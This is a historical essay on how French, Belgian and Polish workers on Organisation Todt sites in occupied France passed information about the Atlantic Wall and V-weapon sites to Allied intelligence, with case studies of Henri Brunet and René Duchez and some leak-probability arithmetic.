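# Workers on German construction sites as a source of Allied intelligence, 1940–1945

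## Which workers were free to inform, and why some did

During the Second World War, Germany built thousands of concrete military works in occupied western Europe. They included the coastal defences known as the Atlantic Wall, shelters for U-boats, and sites for the V-weapons, the V-1 flying bomb and the V-2 rocket. Some of the people who worked on them passed plans and observations to the resistance, which sent them to London.

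The Organisation Todt (OT), the German state construction organisation that built military works across occupied Europe, worked through German building firms and local subcontractors. It never had enough German workers. From 1942, according to D-Day Overlord's *Todt Organization (TO)*, a popular account of the Atlantic Wall, prisoners of war and locally recruited civilians did most of the work. A carpenter from the next village, a Belgian labourer living in a hut and a man under armed guard might all work on the same bunker. Very few workers could tell London what they saw, and where a man slept had a lot to do with whether he could.

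### The kinds of worker

Contract workers were civilians who took paid work with the OT or with a firm building for it. Many signed under pressure, because they could find no other building work or because the alternative was a factory in Germany. Spoerer cautions in *Forced Labor in the Third Reich* that "voluntary" is an awkward word for people whose whole country was under pressure from the occupation authorities. He is writing about foreigners employed inside Germany, but the same caution applies to workers on the French coast.

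A conscripted worker was a civilian forced by law or a labour raid to work for the OT. The OT usually paid him and often did not lock him up. He was a forced labourer but not a prisoner, though popular accounts often confuse the two.

The German army decided where prisoners of war worked. Most French prisoners of war were in Germany. The prisoners of war on building sites in France were more often colonial troops, whom the Germans kept in camps there, or Soviet soldiers, whom they had brought west. Camp prisoners were held in concentration or punishment camps and made to work under guard.

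A placed agent was a member of a network (a clandestine group that collected intelligence and sent it to London) who took a job on a site to report on it. Unlike the other terms, which describe a worker's legal position, this one describes the worker's purpose. The OT normally listed placed agents as ordinary contract workers, as the network intended.

The table gives the usual situation of each. There were plenty of exceptions, especially among conscripted workers, whose treatment varied from site to site.

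| Kind of worker | Home at night | Leave | Local language | Knew someone in a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract worker, local | Usually | Yes | Yes | Possibly, through family or trade |
| Contract worker from elsewhere | No: barracks or lodgings | Some | Depended on origin | Seldom at first |
| Conscripted worker | If he lived close by; otherwise barracks | With a permit | Yes, if French | Possibly, if near home |
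| Prisoner of war | No | No | Seldom | Very seldom |
| Camp prisoner | No | No | Seldom | Almost never |
| Placed agent | Usually | Yes | Yes | Always |

A worker who went home after his shift could draw from memory what he had paced out during the day and hand the drawing to a neighbour without anyone wondering why they had met. When he had leave, he could carry it to another town. He also spoke the language, so he could ask a lorry driver where the cement was going. A camp prisoner might pour the same concrete for more hours a day but have no one to give a drawing to, although a few prisoners found ways round this.

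### French, Belgian and Polish workers

French workers faced increasingly harsh labour measures. In June 1942 Pierre Laval, the head of the Vichy government, asked skilled men to volunteer for work in Germany in return for the release of French prisoners of war. Too few went, and a law of 4 September 1942 then allowed the state to direct men aged 18 to 50, and unmarried women aged 21 to 35, to any work it thought necessary. On 16 February 1943 Vichy introduced the compulsory labour service, the *Service du travail obligatoire* or STO, which called up young men for two years' work by year of birth, starting with those born between 1920 and 1922. Most conscripts went to Germany, but the authorities could also send them to OT sites in France. A Frenchman forced to work on the coast might therefore be anywhere from the next parish to two hundred kilometres from home.

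The STO also brought recruits to the resistance. D-Day Overlord's *French resistance in Normandy* puts the strength of the Norman resistance after the law at about ten thousand men and women, some two thousand of them fighters. That round figure covers every sort of resister, including those who sheltered airmen or cut railway lines, so it isn't a count of people reporting on building sites. But the growth of the resistance meant that a French worker in Normandy in late 1943 was more likely than a year earlier to have a cousin or workmate who knew whom to talk to.

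Belgians came to the same sites by a different route. The German military administration in Brussels governed Belgium together with the French departments of Nord and Pas-de-Calais, so a gang of Belgians could move to the coast near Calais without leaving its territory. The administration made labour compulsory within that territory in March 1942 and extended the obligation to include work in Germany in October. French-speaking Belgians could get by in a French village, but Dutch speakers from Flanders found it harder, except in the strip near Dunkirk where older people still spoke Flemish.

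Lehrer (2011), in *Belgian Jews Working for the Organisation Todt (OT)*, describes how differently Belgians on the same site could be treated. From 13 June 1942 the Germans conscripted Jews from Belgium for OT camps, nearly all of them along the northern French coast, with one inland at Les Mazures in the Ardennes. Non-Jewish Belgian volunteers worked on the same sites for what Lehrer calls fair wages and were generally treated better. (Spoerer's doubts about the word "volunteer" apply here too.) The Jewish conscripts lived in camps under degrading conditions and were afterwards sent to concentration camps. Both groups could see the same gun emplacements, but although the Jewish workers were legally conscripts, their chances of getting a message out were much closer to those of camp prisoners.

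Polish workers in France fell into two groups that a German labour list might not distinguish. Roughly half a million Polish immigrants had settled in France before the war, many of them miners and their families in Nord and Pas-de-Calais. They had houses, parishes and clubs, and spoke French at least at work. In 1941 Aleksander Kawałkowski, the former Polish consul general in Lille, founded a Polish resistance organisation that recruited among them. A miner's son who took a job on a V-weapon site in Pas-de-Calais was about as free as a Frenchman and may have found it easier to contact a network. The Germans brought the other group from Poland. These workers slept in barracks and knew nobody outside, and many spoke no French.

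### Were the informers forced labourers?

Most of the sources whom historians can name were paid workers who had some skill the OT needed and went home in the evening. René Duchez, who got a plan out of the OT's office in Caen, was a house painter with a decorating job there. André Comps, who copied drawings at a V-1 launching site, was a draughtsman whom a network had placed in the job. Engineers, surveyors, hauliers and building contractors appear in the same histories. Conscripted workers also talked, and had every reason to, so popular accounts that credit slave labourers with giving away the Atlantic Wall are partly right.

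General accounts also suggest that some informants were in the resistance before they took the job, though these accounts may be unreliable. D-Day Overlord describes resistance members getting themselves hired as workers, surveying the German positions and sending the results to England by carrier pigeon.

Contractors who copied plans for London were unusual, though no more so than informants in other trades. In *L'industrie française des travaux publics (1940-1945)*, Barjot (1992) found few true collaborators and few authentic resisters among employers across the French public works industry. They behaved much like the rest of the French population.

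The list of names also has a bias that nobody can fully correct. A network knew its members and could put them forward for recognition after the war. A conscripted labourer who told his brother-in-law about a new battery left no record, though the brother-in-law may have passed the news on and it may have reached London in a report under another man's code name. The evidence is therefore good enough to reject the claim that informers were typically forced labourers, but too thin to show what share of the raw information began with them.

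### Henri Dobert

Henri Dobert's construction job and his spying are both on record. He was born on 31 January 1915 and belonged to a resistance cell of the Buckmaster organisation, named after Maurice Buckmaster, who headed the French section of Britain's sabotage service, the Special Operations Executive. His task was to gather information on construction, positions and troop movements in the sector of Cabourg and Houlgate, two seaside resorts on the Normandy coast east of the river Orne. The OT hired him to work on the Atlantic Wall, and the job let him collect this information. The Gestapo arrested him, and the Germans shot him near Rouen on 9 December 1943.

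It is unclear whether he joined the cell before or after he started work for the OT. He was a placed agent if the cell sent him there, or a contract worker who chose to inform if it recruited him on the job. Either way, he was not a slave labourer smuggling out secrets. It is also unclear how much of his information reached London and whether any of it was new to people there.

He died at a bad time for the Norman resistance. D-Day Overlord recounts that in the last months of 1943 the Gestapo made a series of arrests in the region's main networks, including Alliance and Zero-France. Anyone on a coastal site who was considering informing that winter would have had examples of the danger to weigh.

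### Why some talked and most did not

Survivors most often give patriotism as their motive, and there is no reason to doubt this for committed network members. In *My Comrades Are Dead*, a French intelligence officer's memoir of his own network, Eleuthère, Nord (1963) writes that he and his comrades joined expecting to die. He wrote in anger, to answer people who said after the war that the resistance had achieved nothing. Because his memoir is about people who had already chosen to join, it tells us little about why a plasterer at Houlgate with three children might have informed.

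Resentment of conscription was probably more common among the workers. A man whom the STO had taken from his farm, or whose son it had taken, had a personal grievance on top of any political one. But resentful workers were also the most likely to run away at the first chance, and once they had, they could no longer observe the site.

Pay mostly discouraged workers from informing. Barjot found that French public works shrank sharply during the war and that German contracts were the only part of the business to grow. German firms took most of the profit, but there was enough work for many new French companies to appear. Losing the OT's custom could force a small builder to close and leave a labourer without a wage, and after February 1943 the labourer might perhaps be sent to work in Germany as well. A network might cover an agent's expenses, but it could hardly make up for such losses.

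Workers also had several reasons to fear passing information to the Allies. Spying was punishable by death, and the Germans might take reprisals against a worker's family or village. A fellow worker might report him for a reward or to settle a quarrel. A conscript who lived at home was freer to pass information than a prisoner, but the Gestapo could easily reach his family.

More workers may have kept quiet because nobody asked them for information than for any of these other reasons. A worker who never met a recruiter had no particular reason to notice the thickness of a roof or the direction of a concrete ramp, or to know that such details were worth risking his life to report.

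### The OT as a place to hide

A common motive for taking a job with the Organisation Todt (OT) was to stay in France. Young men in the age classes called up by the compulsory labour service (STO) could avoid deportation by working for the OT on the French coast. This had official backing from 21 October 1943, when the German authorities exempted OT workers from removal to Germany. The OT needed labour for the Atlantic Wall and the V-weapon sites, and exempting workers cost less than raising their wages.

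D-Day Overlord names draft dodgers and prisoners of war as the people who most often did the building. The draft dodgers could include both men who had hidden in the OT and men whom the Germans had caught and sent there. Either way, the OT was filling its sites with people who had already tried to evade a German demand.

The exemption must have brought some potential informers to the sites, but it also gave men who had taken the job to stay out of trouble a good reason not to inform. An OT worker who attracted suspicion, or simply lost his job, also lost his protection against deportation.

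The benefit to networks was clearer. A fit man of twenty-two walking about Normandy in early 1944 needed to explain why he was not in Germany, and he could do so with an OT card. The card also helped him explain his presence on the coast, where the Germans restricted movement. Nord mentions the risks that one group of young Eleuthère agents ran by constantly moving about there.

### The arithmetic of large numbers

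Given so many reasons to keep quiet, how did anything get out? Part of the answer is the size of the workforce. Suppose each of *n* workers informs with probability *p*, and each decides without regard to the others. One worker stays silent with probability 1 − *p*. All of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one informer is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If only one in 10,000 workers were willing to inform, a workforce of 15,000 would contain an average of 1.5 informers, and the chance of at least one would be about 78%. A workforce that size would therefore probably include an informer even if almost all its members were loyal, frightened or indifferent.

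The answer depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows. If *p* is one in 100,000, the chance of at least one informer among the same 15,000 workers drops to 14%. If it is one in 1,000, an informer is practically certain. The formula shows why a large workforce is hard to keep silent, but we can't use it to determine whether a given site leaked.

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to put numbers on a similar problem. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know how long a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could stay secret. He treated leaks as rare and independent events and assumed that a single one is enough to end the secret. If *N* people know it, and each has a chance *p* of giving it away in a year, then his probability of exposure after *t* years is

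*L* = 1 − e^(−*tφ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

To estimate *p* he used three secrets that came out: the American surveillance programme PRISM, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and the FBI's faulty forensic science. He assumed that by the time each became public its chance of exposure had reached at least one half, then worked backwards. PRISM, with 30,000 people over six years, gives about 4 in a million per person per year. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives 2.45 in 10,000, about sixty times higher. For 15,000 people over one year, his formula gives a chance of exposure of about 6% with the lower figure and 62% with the higher.

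An oddity in the formula narrows the gap. The term *φ* can never exceed 1, so the chance of exposure in the first year can't exceed about 63%, however many people share the secret. With the higher *p*, the simple formula gives more than 97%.

Grimes acknowledges "considerable and unavoidable ambiguity" in his inputs. The 30,000 is the entire staff of the National Security Agency, most of whom probably knew nothing of PRISM, and the figure for Tuskegee comes from modern staffing levels. He deliberately chose large headcounts to be generous to the conspirators. Dating the FBI scandal from the founding of its laboratory, rather than from the first known warnings, would make *p* for that case about ten times smaller. All three secrets also got out, and secrets that held are necessarily missing from the sample.

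Even with better inputs, the model would fit a building site badly. Grimes assumes that conspirators want to keep the secret, but conscripted labourers had no such wish, which argues for a higher *p*. He also leaves out exposure by outsiders, and an agent who got himself hired on a site was in effect an outsider. Finally, a single leak ends a political cover-up, but a bunker was still standing after someone had reported it.

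Both calculations assume that workers decided independently whether to inform, and this is their weakest assumption. A recruiter who won over one surveyor could ask him for names, and an arrest could quickly silence a whole work gang. Suppose a network reaches only one site in ten, and that one worker in 1,000 informs at those sites while nobody does elsewhere. Averaged over all the sites, *p* is still one in 10,000, but the informers are concentrated at a few of them. The chance that any particular site of 15,000 workers has an informer is then about 10%, compared with 78% under the simple formula.

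The workers also did not all have the same *p*. If 10,000 of the 15,000 are prisoners with almost no way of reaching anyone outside, only the other 5,000 count, and the chance falls to about 39%.

### From an informer to a report

To be useful, an informer had to see something that mattered, record it accurately and pass it to someone who could get it across the Channel before it went out of date. If one informer in ten managed all of that, *p* in the first example drops from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and the probability falls from 78% to 14%.

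Nord shows what the Eleuthère network considered a usable report. Number 407, one of its regular dispatches on coastal defence, dates from April 1944 and had only seven pages of text. It detailed the fortifications from Le Havre to Le Tréport, the areas the Germans planned to flood, and the field works around Rouen. It also included sketches of defences at places as far apart as Calais, Bayonne and Toulon, so no single labourer could have produced it. Nord singles out an older report on the defences north of Le Havre for including the signals installations, whose destruction would cause the most confusion. The network expected agents to inspect objectives themselves, because the Germans laid false minefields and built dummy pillboxes. A worker who mentioned "a big new blockhouse by the lighthouse" gave the network a place to send an agent.

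Getting intelligence to the Allies was as hard as gathering it. Nord writes that by the spring of 1944, a little intelligence with good communications was worth more than many observations that no one could transmit.

Eleuthère also never had enough people. It had agents along most of the French coast, but when one of its officers, whom Nord calls Bardin, mapped the areas they covered, he found many blanks. Thousands of men worked on building sites all along that coast, so the blanks came from a shortage of agents rather than of witnesses. Nord recounts the conversation that followed between Bardin and the network's chief, Hubert de Lagarde, as dialogue, presumably in his own wording. London would not say where the landing was to be, so the two men had to guess where to concentrate. They ruled out the Flemish coast because the Germans could flood it, most of the shore between Calais and the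 Seine because of its cliffs, and Languedoc because of its lagoons and shallow water. That left Normandy and Provence. Eleuthère stepped up its work between Le Havre and Cherbourg from 1943, and between Marseille and Nice in 1944. The Allies landed in both regions, though Nord himself says the choice had been a gamble.

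## What a worker could learn from his job

Workers with access, meaning jobs that let them see, hear, handle or copy useful information, were not always the ones willing to inform. A labourer who hated the Germans might know little beyond his own trench, while a draughtsman who had never thought of resisting might have the plan of a whole battery on his desk. Unskilled men, who dug, carried and poured, made up the largest group. According to an Allied intelligence handbook, the OT's workforce in the west had about two skilled construction workers for every three unskilled.

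### Who saw what

A labourer knew exactly where the site was. He could pace out the foundations, note which way an opening or a ramp faced, and see from week to week how far the work had got. Joseph Heronard, a 29-year-old from a village near Cherbourg, had worked for the Germans on a very large site in a valley about eight miles south-east of the port. After the Germans retreated, he described it to the war correspondent Frederick Graham, who reported his account in *29 robot nests set in Cherbourg area* (1944). Heronard knew the proportions of the concrete mix, and that the steel rods were half an inch thick and formed 18-inch squares. He said the workers were requisitioned Frenchmen, Spanish men and Russian women, many of whom the German foremen beat. He also knew that a French company held a subcontract under the OT, and that work had stopped about two months earlier because of the bombing.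 Nothing in Graham's dispatch suggests that Heronard had passed any of this to an intelligence network, though most of it would have been useful to one.

Labourers and carpenters could also see parts of a bunker that were later hidden. Before pouring the concrete, they put up timber shuttering, wired the steel bars together and left holes for doorways, cables and ventilation pipes. At that stage, anyone on the scaffolding could see how the rooms connected. Once the roof was on, aerial photographs could show only the outside.

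Workers who had helped to pour a new strongpoint might also know which positions were real and where the garrison had gone. *Interrogation of Generalleutnant Rudolf Schmetzer* (1947), a German general's post-war account of fortress building in Normandy, describes how troops on the east coast of the Cotentin peninsula moved into new concrete strongpoints as soon as these were ready. They demolished the old field positions or blocked and mined them to serve as dummies.

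Lorry drivers and railwaymen could count loads of cement, steel and timber, and they often knew where the loads came from. A driver might never get past the unloading point, so he could have a good idea of how much concrete a site was using without knowing the shape of what was being built. But his work took him from place to place, and a railwayman at a junction could compare the traffic going to several sites without visiting any of them.

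Electricians and fitters usually arrived when the concrete shell was well advanced, and they saw the equipment. Standard bunkers had telephones, armoured air intakes and gas-proof doors, and some had periscopes. An electrician who ran an unusual number of telephone lines into one bunker could reasonably guess that it was a command post. Nord valued reports that included details like signals installations.

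Even a fitter might leave a site before its most important equipment arrived. In the Channel Islands, the Organisation Todt (OT) built the heaviest works, while the army's fortress engineers mounted the heavy weapons. Where the Germans divided the work this way on the mainland, a civilian could finish a gun casemate without seeing the gun.

A clerk dealt with names, orders and pay lists. From a pay list he could tell how many men worked on a site, which firms employed them and what trades they had. Some pay arrangements also recorded output. On Guernsey a team of eight plasterers negotiated £12 a week each, provided they plastered 35 square metres in a ten-hour shift. A clerk who handled the paperwork for such an agreement could work out how much wall had been plastered, even from an office many miles away, though he might not know exactly where the wall was.

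Surveyors and draughtsmen could learn the most about any one building. A surveyor set out its position, levels and bearings, so he could supply exact measurements, while a labourer could only pace out distances. A draughtsman handled drawings that showed wall thicknesses, underground rooms and exits together, and he could sometimes copy these drawings.

A subcontractor could see less of each building than its draughtsman did, but he might know several sites at once. He had to price the work, order materials and send men where the OT wanted them, so he learned about some jobs before they began. Small local builders also occasionally worked directly for the army, which Schmetzer mentions as an exception among the jobs that the fortress engineers directed themselves. A contractor with men at three strongpoints would notice if the Germans suddenly moved all his carpenters to one of them, and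 he had a business reason to ask why.

### An illustration: counting cement lorries

How much could a lorry driver's count reveal? The following calculation is an illustration, not a reconstruction of a real report. Suppose the OT is building a bunker with a roof 30 metres long, 20 metres wide and 2 metres thick. (Two metres was the German minimum for the roof of a permanent work.) The roof needs

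30 × 20 × 2 = 1,200 cubic metres of concrete.

Heronard's figures for the mix are two and a half measures of sand to one of cement. A cubic metre of loose cement weighs roughly 1.4 tonnes. Mixed with two and a half cubic metres of sand and enough water, it makes only about 2.65 cubic metres, because the cement and water fill the gaps between the grains of sand. The roof's 1,200 cubic metres therefore take about 453 such batches, which contain about 634 tonnes of cement. If each lorry carries three tonnes, that is about 211 loads.

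Heronard did not mention gravel, however. He may have left it out of his account, or he may have used "sand" for a mixture of sand and gravel. If the workers added as much gravel as sand, each batch would make about 4.15 cubic metres, and the roof would need only about 405 tonnes of cement, or 135 loads.

An analyst in London could reverse the calculation to find a roof's thickness, using a driver's report of 135 loads of cement and the roof's length and width from a photograph. The roof would be 2 metres thick if the mix contained gravel, but just under 1.3 metres if it did not. The driver's count is therefore much more useful if a labourer has also reported the mix, and neither man needs to know that the other exists.

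The estimate is also uncertain because some of the cement goes into walls, floors and roads. The OT's transport on Guernsey included French vehicles dating back to 1914, so three tonnes a load is only a convenient assumption. A driver also sees only his own trips unless he counts the other vehicles at the gate. The total is probably good enough to distinguish a storage hut from a heavy bunker, but it can't show how thick a particular roof is.

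A count was a more reliable guide to progress. Schmetzer writes that the Normandy railways were so overloaded that the builders could hardly keep any materials in stock. Deliveries sometimes stopped altogether and the small reserves repeatedly ran out, so the concrete mixers could not run for long without new cement. The railways got worse in the autumn of 1943, and at the beginning of December the Germans stopped starting new concrete fortifications in the sector and only finished those under way. A railwayman who noticed that the cement wagons had stopped would have had a good idea of the slowdown almost as soon as the engineers did, without going near the coast.

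The builders tried to pour each bunker in one continuous operation, because joints between old and new concrete weakened the structure. Before they began, they needed either most of the cement on site or a steady supply. A sudden run of cement deliveries to a site where the shuttering was already up therefore suggested that a roof was about to be poured.

### Standard designs

The Germans built their coastal bunkers from books of plans for more than 600 approved types, a system called *Regelbau* (standard construction), and used over 200 standard armour parts. Whitlock, a writer of popular military history, lists Types 134, 272, 501, 622, 669, 677 and 683 among the numbered designs, many of which the OT borrowed from the Westwall on Germany's frontier.

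Standard bunker designs saved both the Germans and Allied intelligence a great deal of work. If a draughtsman near Caen copied the drawing of a Type 633, a bunker for an automatic mortar, analysts could use it for every other Type 633 on the coast, including those where the network had nobody in the office. If a labourer elsewhere could report the place and either the type number or enough outside dimensions to identify the type, the drawing supplied most of the rest, including the layout of the rooms. The drawing also made a driver's count of deliveries easier to interpret. A Type 633 took 845 cubic metres of concrete and 40 tons of steel, so analysts could roughly estimate from the loads delivered how much work remained.

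Even without a drawing, typical dimensions were useful. The American Military Intelligence Service's *German Coastal Defenses* (1943) included these averages for concrete works that the OT had built on the coast, to help readers estimate their strength:

| | Observation posts | Personnel shelters | Ammunition magazines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | 3 to 5 feet | 2½ to 3 feet | 3 feet |
| Roof | 6½ feet | 3 to 5 feet | 3 feet |
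| Soil above underground works | 6½ feet | 0 to 3 feet | 0 to 4 feet |

A worker who measured a roof 6½ feet thick had probably found something more important than an ordinary shelter. If he measured three feet, he could not tell from the thickness whether the structure would hold soldiers or shells. The averages probably also combine reinforced field positions, for which German rules called for about one metre of concrete overhead, with permanent ones, which required at least two metres, whatever they housed.

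The builders did not always follow the standard plan. Whitlock explains that they could adapt each type to the ground or to a tactical need, and that the armed services had their own versions. A Type 677 might have an H after its number for the army (*Heer*), an M for the navy (*Marine*) or an L for the air force (*Luftwaffe*). An analyst could not tell from the number alone which way the bunker faced, what was next to it or whether the Germans had finished it. For that he still needed somebody at the site, though that person could have much less access than a draughtsman.

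### Knowing what it was for

Most workers knew what kind of structure they were building, but the organisation of the work kept many of them from learning its purpose. In the part of Normandy that Schmetzer describes, an army corps made the tactical decisions, the fortress engineers turned them into plans, and the OT received its instructions from the engineers. The foreman of a French subcontractor was a further step away from those decisions. He could work out what a bunker was for if it had an opening for a gun, but if a structure was meant for a new kind of weapon, he had nothing to compare it with.

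The sites for the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb, and the V-2, a long-range rocket, were the hardest to interpret. Heronard told Graham that all the workers on his site believed it was for launching rockets. Graham looked around and found nothing that resembled launching equipment. His dispatch is dated 25 June 1944, twelve days after the first V-1 hit London, so the villagers had a new reason to think of German secret weapons.

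Later investigators reached a different conclusion. In February 1945 an Allied mission inspected the V-weapon programme's seven very large works in northern France, which the Allies called the large sites. According to *CROSSBOW*, a chapter of the official American history of the air war, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the mission found that the two near Cherbourg, at Martinvast and Sottevast, were for storing, assembling and firing V-1s. Graham does not name the site he visited, but if it was one of these and the mission was right, Heronard and his workmates had identified the wrong weapon. They were still right that the Germans meant to fire something from the site, and their mistake did not make their measurements less useful.

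The smaller V-1 sites were also puzzling. Many had long concrete buildings that looked like skis from the air. These stored the flying bombs, but Graham wrote that their use was unknown, even though the Allies had by then captured several sites. An informer who reported the length and shape of such a building in 1943 but could not explain it therefore did no worse than a journalist who could see the captured sites.

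When nobody knew what a site was for, people guessed. The official American history records several rumours from 1943. One said that the Germans would bombard London with containers of "Red Death", and another that they would fire enormous tanks of poison gas and kill every living creature in the British Isles. They were also said to be building a huge refrigeration plant on the French coast, to fill the Channel with icebergs or drop clouds of ice over England to stop the bombers. The history does not trace these stories to particular workers, and some may have begun far from any building site, but it does mention new rumours arriving in a growing number of underground reports. A report could thus give a correct location and a ridiculous explanation, and an analyst who discarded it because of the explanation would also have lost the location.

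A few military and civilian analysts thought the suspected launching sites might be a gigantic hoax, meant to frighten the Allies or draw effort away from the invasion. General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe, still had not ruled this out in February 1944. A worker who had tied steel and poured thick walls around it could report that a site was not made of canvas and plywood, but he could not tell whether it was a very expensive feint, because he would have done the same work on a real launching site.

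Most of the scientists and technicians took the threat seriously, but they greatly overestimated the weapons. They thought the large sites might be for rockets weighing as much as 100 tons, when the V-2 weighed about twelve. The size of the buildings may well have encouraged the error. To correct it, the Allies needed information about the weapon itself rather than more accurate measurements of the concrete, but workers in France seldom had such information.

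Watten, a large site near the Channel coast, was the hardest to explain. The Allies noticed the work there in May 1943 and bombed it without knowing its purpose. On 27 August, 187 American B-17 bombers attacked, and smaller raids followed on 30 August and 7 September. The Allied mission that examined the captured site in 1945 had free access to the whole building and as much time as it wanted, which no wartime informer could offer. It concluded that the Germans had designed Watten as an underground factory for chemicals used in firing both V-weapons. Yet it also wrote, after an exhaustive study, that "no real clue has ever been found."

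Historians now generally think the Germans began Watten as a bunker for storing, fuelling and launching V-2s. After the August raid, the Germans gave up on launching rockets there and turned the part they could still finish into a plant for liquid oxygen, which the rocket needed as well as fuel. The mission's chemical factory fits this second plan better. A worker who had somehow learned Watten's purpose in July 1943 could have sent London a correct report that was out of date by the winter.

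## Construction plans copied in offices and workshops

A worker who saw only part of a bunker might still come across a drawing of the whole thing, because several offices and firms needed copies of the plans. When the fortress engineers designed a battery, the OT's site office needed the drawings to order materials, and the German firm needed them to set out the foundations. The French subcontractor's carpenters and steel fixers needed at least the sheets for their own work. In a hypothetical case where eight offices and firms each received ten sheets, and received all ten again after each of two revisions, there would be 240 sheets for one battery. Every revision left outdated drawings that somebody was supposed to collect and burn.

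The Germans also drew up papers about longer stretches of coast. *Les bunkers du Mur de l'Atlantique (étude en cours)*, patrimoine.bzh's study of the bunkers in Brittany, lists what German archives hold: construction status reports, maps of the numbered strongpoints, minefield plans, and detailed plans of some positions, mostly coastal batteries. The archives contain no complete inventory of the fortifications with their exact locations, so historians have no master list for checking a map that a resister said he had stolen.

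Local people could get near construction plans because the German staffs lived in French towns and bought services there. A staff without a copying machine used a local printer. German offices occupied French buildings, which needed painters and electricians. The Germans gave contractors the drawings for their part of the job, so contractors did not have to steal them. A draughtsman could copy plans at his own desk, as André Comps later did at a V-1 site.

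### Henri Brunet

The best documented case in Caen is that of Henri Brunet, a businessman whom the German army made its printer. The main account is AASSDN's *Des copies des plans de la Wehrmacht détournées par un homme tranquille* (2023), from the bulletin of an association of French secret service veterans. It relies heavily on a 1963 newspaper article by General Raymond Pédron, who cited the file the Germans had compiled for Brunet's trial.

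Brunet was born in Caen in 1902 and ran a cardboard business in Paris before the war. He was a reserve captain until an ear infection and a serious operation ended his service. After the defeat of 1940 he took his family back to Caen, where he hoped life would be easier, and set up a small workshop for copying plans in the rue Saint-Manvieu. Almost at once, a German staff officer told him that unless he did the army's work, the Germans would requisition the workshop and he would have to leave.

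By early April 1941 Brunet was in touch with Louis Esparre, a state engineer in the neighbouring department of the Orne and an agent of the SR Air, the French air force's intelligence service. AASSDN does not settle which of them approached the other. Brunet agreed to pass on whatever he learned about the German army, along with any copies he could make.

Workshops of this kind normally copied plans by contact printing. The printer laid the draughtsman's drawing, made on translucent paper, over a sheet of light-sensitive paper, exposed both to a strong light and developed the lower sheet. The original was unmarked and could be printed again, so an extra copy took only a few minutes and one more sheet of paper, and no plan was missing afterwards.

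The Germans posted two non-commissioned officers in the workshop to prevent unauthorised copying. According to the trial file, they never checked how many prints Brunet made. They wrote letters, read newspapers and wandered into the other rooms, and Brunet told the court that they also fell asleep or went out. Because a printer always spoils a few sheets, the guards would have had to add up the good prints, the spoiled ones and the unused paper, and compare the total with the paper they had issued.

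In April and May 1941 Brunet gave Esparre about fifteen reproductions, including two soil plans of coastal areas, four or five plans of fortifications on the Norman coast, a diagram of a signals network and a plan for evacuating Caen. At the end of the year Esparre had himself transferred to Perpignan because he was worried by arrests among his contacts in Paris. Robert Jeanne, a reserve air force lieutenant, took over the network.

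Brunet usually took the copies to Paris himself by train, about once a fortnight. He carried them under his arm, rolled up in newspapers, rather than in his luggage or clothing, where the police would look. Nobody ever caught him with them. The trial file lists general and detailed plans of fortifications, plans of ammunition depots, the port of Trouville and the Cherbourg arsenal, and sketches of artillery positions. He also copied the telephone network and the list of cover names of the 716th Infantry Division, which held the coast near Caen. A list of cover names could be more useful than any one bunker drawing, since it would help analysts understand other German papers.

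The Germans suspected Brunet for most of 1942. A document of the 716th Division shows that by February they had twice noticed him trying to keep back a copy. He apologised, and they let him go. In March three German officers reported nothing else unusual. The Gestapo later searched the whole workshop and found nothing. Brunet then acted insulted and demanded closer supervision.

On 10 October a Major Kretschmann, from German counter-espionage in Paris, came to Caen about a sketch dated 1 October that had reached enemy intelligence, apparently through Brunet. The Germans let Brunet keep the work but required prior authorisation for each print. After he made one without authorisation on 20 October, they banned all copying outside their own offices and bought a printing machine.

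By that time an informer had joined the network. He called himself Rocher and claimed to be a police inspector who worked for General de Gaulle and could get documents to England more quickly. He was working for the Gestapo, and the copies that members of the network gave him became the evidence against them. The Germans arrested Brunet and Jeanne on 11 November 1942 and the others over the following months. A German court martial in Paris tried the group from 3 to 11 May 1943 and sentenced six of them to death. Medical experts concluded that illness had reduced Brunet's responsibility, but the Germans refused him a pardon and executed him on 20 September.

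According to the judgment, 4,000 German army plans had passed through Brunet's hands, and nobody had ever warned him about espionage. In their own file, the Germans blamed the "incomprehensible" carelessness of their military authorities for encouraging him.

*Henri Brunet Imprimeur et résistant*, a short biography by pupils at the École Henri Brunet in Caen, credits him with passing on a copy of every German plan. But 4,000 plans between April 1941 and October 1942 come to about 100 a fortnight, and a newspaper rolled around that many would have been very conspicuous. The fifteen copies from the first two months suggest that he chose the plans that seemed important. The pupils also write that he supplied plans of the coast as far as Dunkirk, but the places in the trial file are all in Normandy.

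AASSDN warns that the trial file is not fully reliable either, because prisoners under interrogation played down what they had done and tried to protect one another. Its list of stolen plans is therefore more likely too short than too long. The file is still strong evidence that German plans had leaked from Brunet's workshop, because the German army had nothing to gain by inventing a leak that embarrassed it.

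### René Duchez

René Duchez, the Caen house painter, is much more famous than Brunet, but the evidence for his story is much weaker. He was born in Nancy in 1903. Theatrum Belli's *In memoriam* says that René Vauclin, a roofer he knew from work, brought him into a small resistance group in the autumn of 1940. In the spring of 1942 the group joined the Organisation civile et militaire (OCM), a national resistance movement, and its intelligence network, Centurie. Duchez ran intelligence on the regional staff, helped by his wife, Odette.

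In the usual version of the story, Duchez applied for a decorating job at a German office in Caen and brought wallpaper samples. While showing them to the Germans, he got hold of a map of the coastal defences and hid it behind a mirror in the building. He came back later on the pretext of continuing the job and took the map away. AASSDN's *1944 : René Duchez dérobe des plans du Mur de l'Atlantique* (2024) dates the theft to 8 May 1942, although the year in its title is 1944.

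Centurie sent the map to Gilbert Renault in Paris. Renault, better known as Colonel Rémy, ran the Confrérie Notre-Dame, one of the largest Free French intelligence networks. Histomag'44, a free, volunteer-produced history magazine, reports that Marcel Girard, the head of Centurie, assumed the map had gone to London, but three weeks after the theft it was still in Renault's basement. By its account, an attempt to send documents with a young courier had failed, and the Gestapo had Renault's description. When Renault learned on 12 June that the Gestapo had arrested and questioned his sisters, he decided to leave France with his family.

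Renault sent the map to Brittany in a suitcase, as registered luggage, and followed on the night train. On 17 June he, his wife and their four children hid in *Les Deux Anges*, a lobster boat, with the map in a biscuit tin. The Germans searched about half the boats at the river mouth, but not this one. That afternoon, at sea, the family boarded N51, a British vessel that looked like a Breton trawler. It reached British waters on Friday 19 June, six weeks after the theft.

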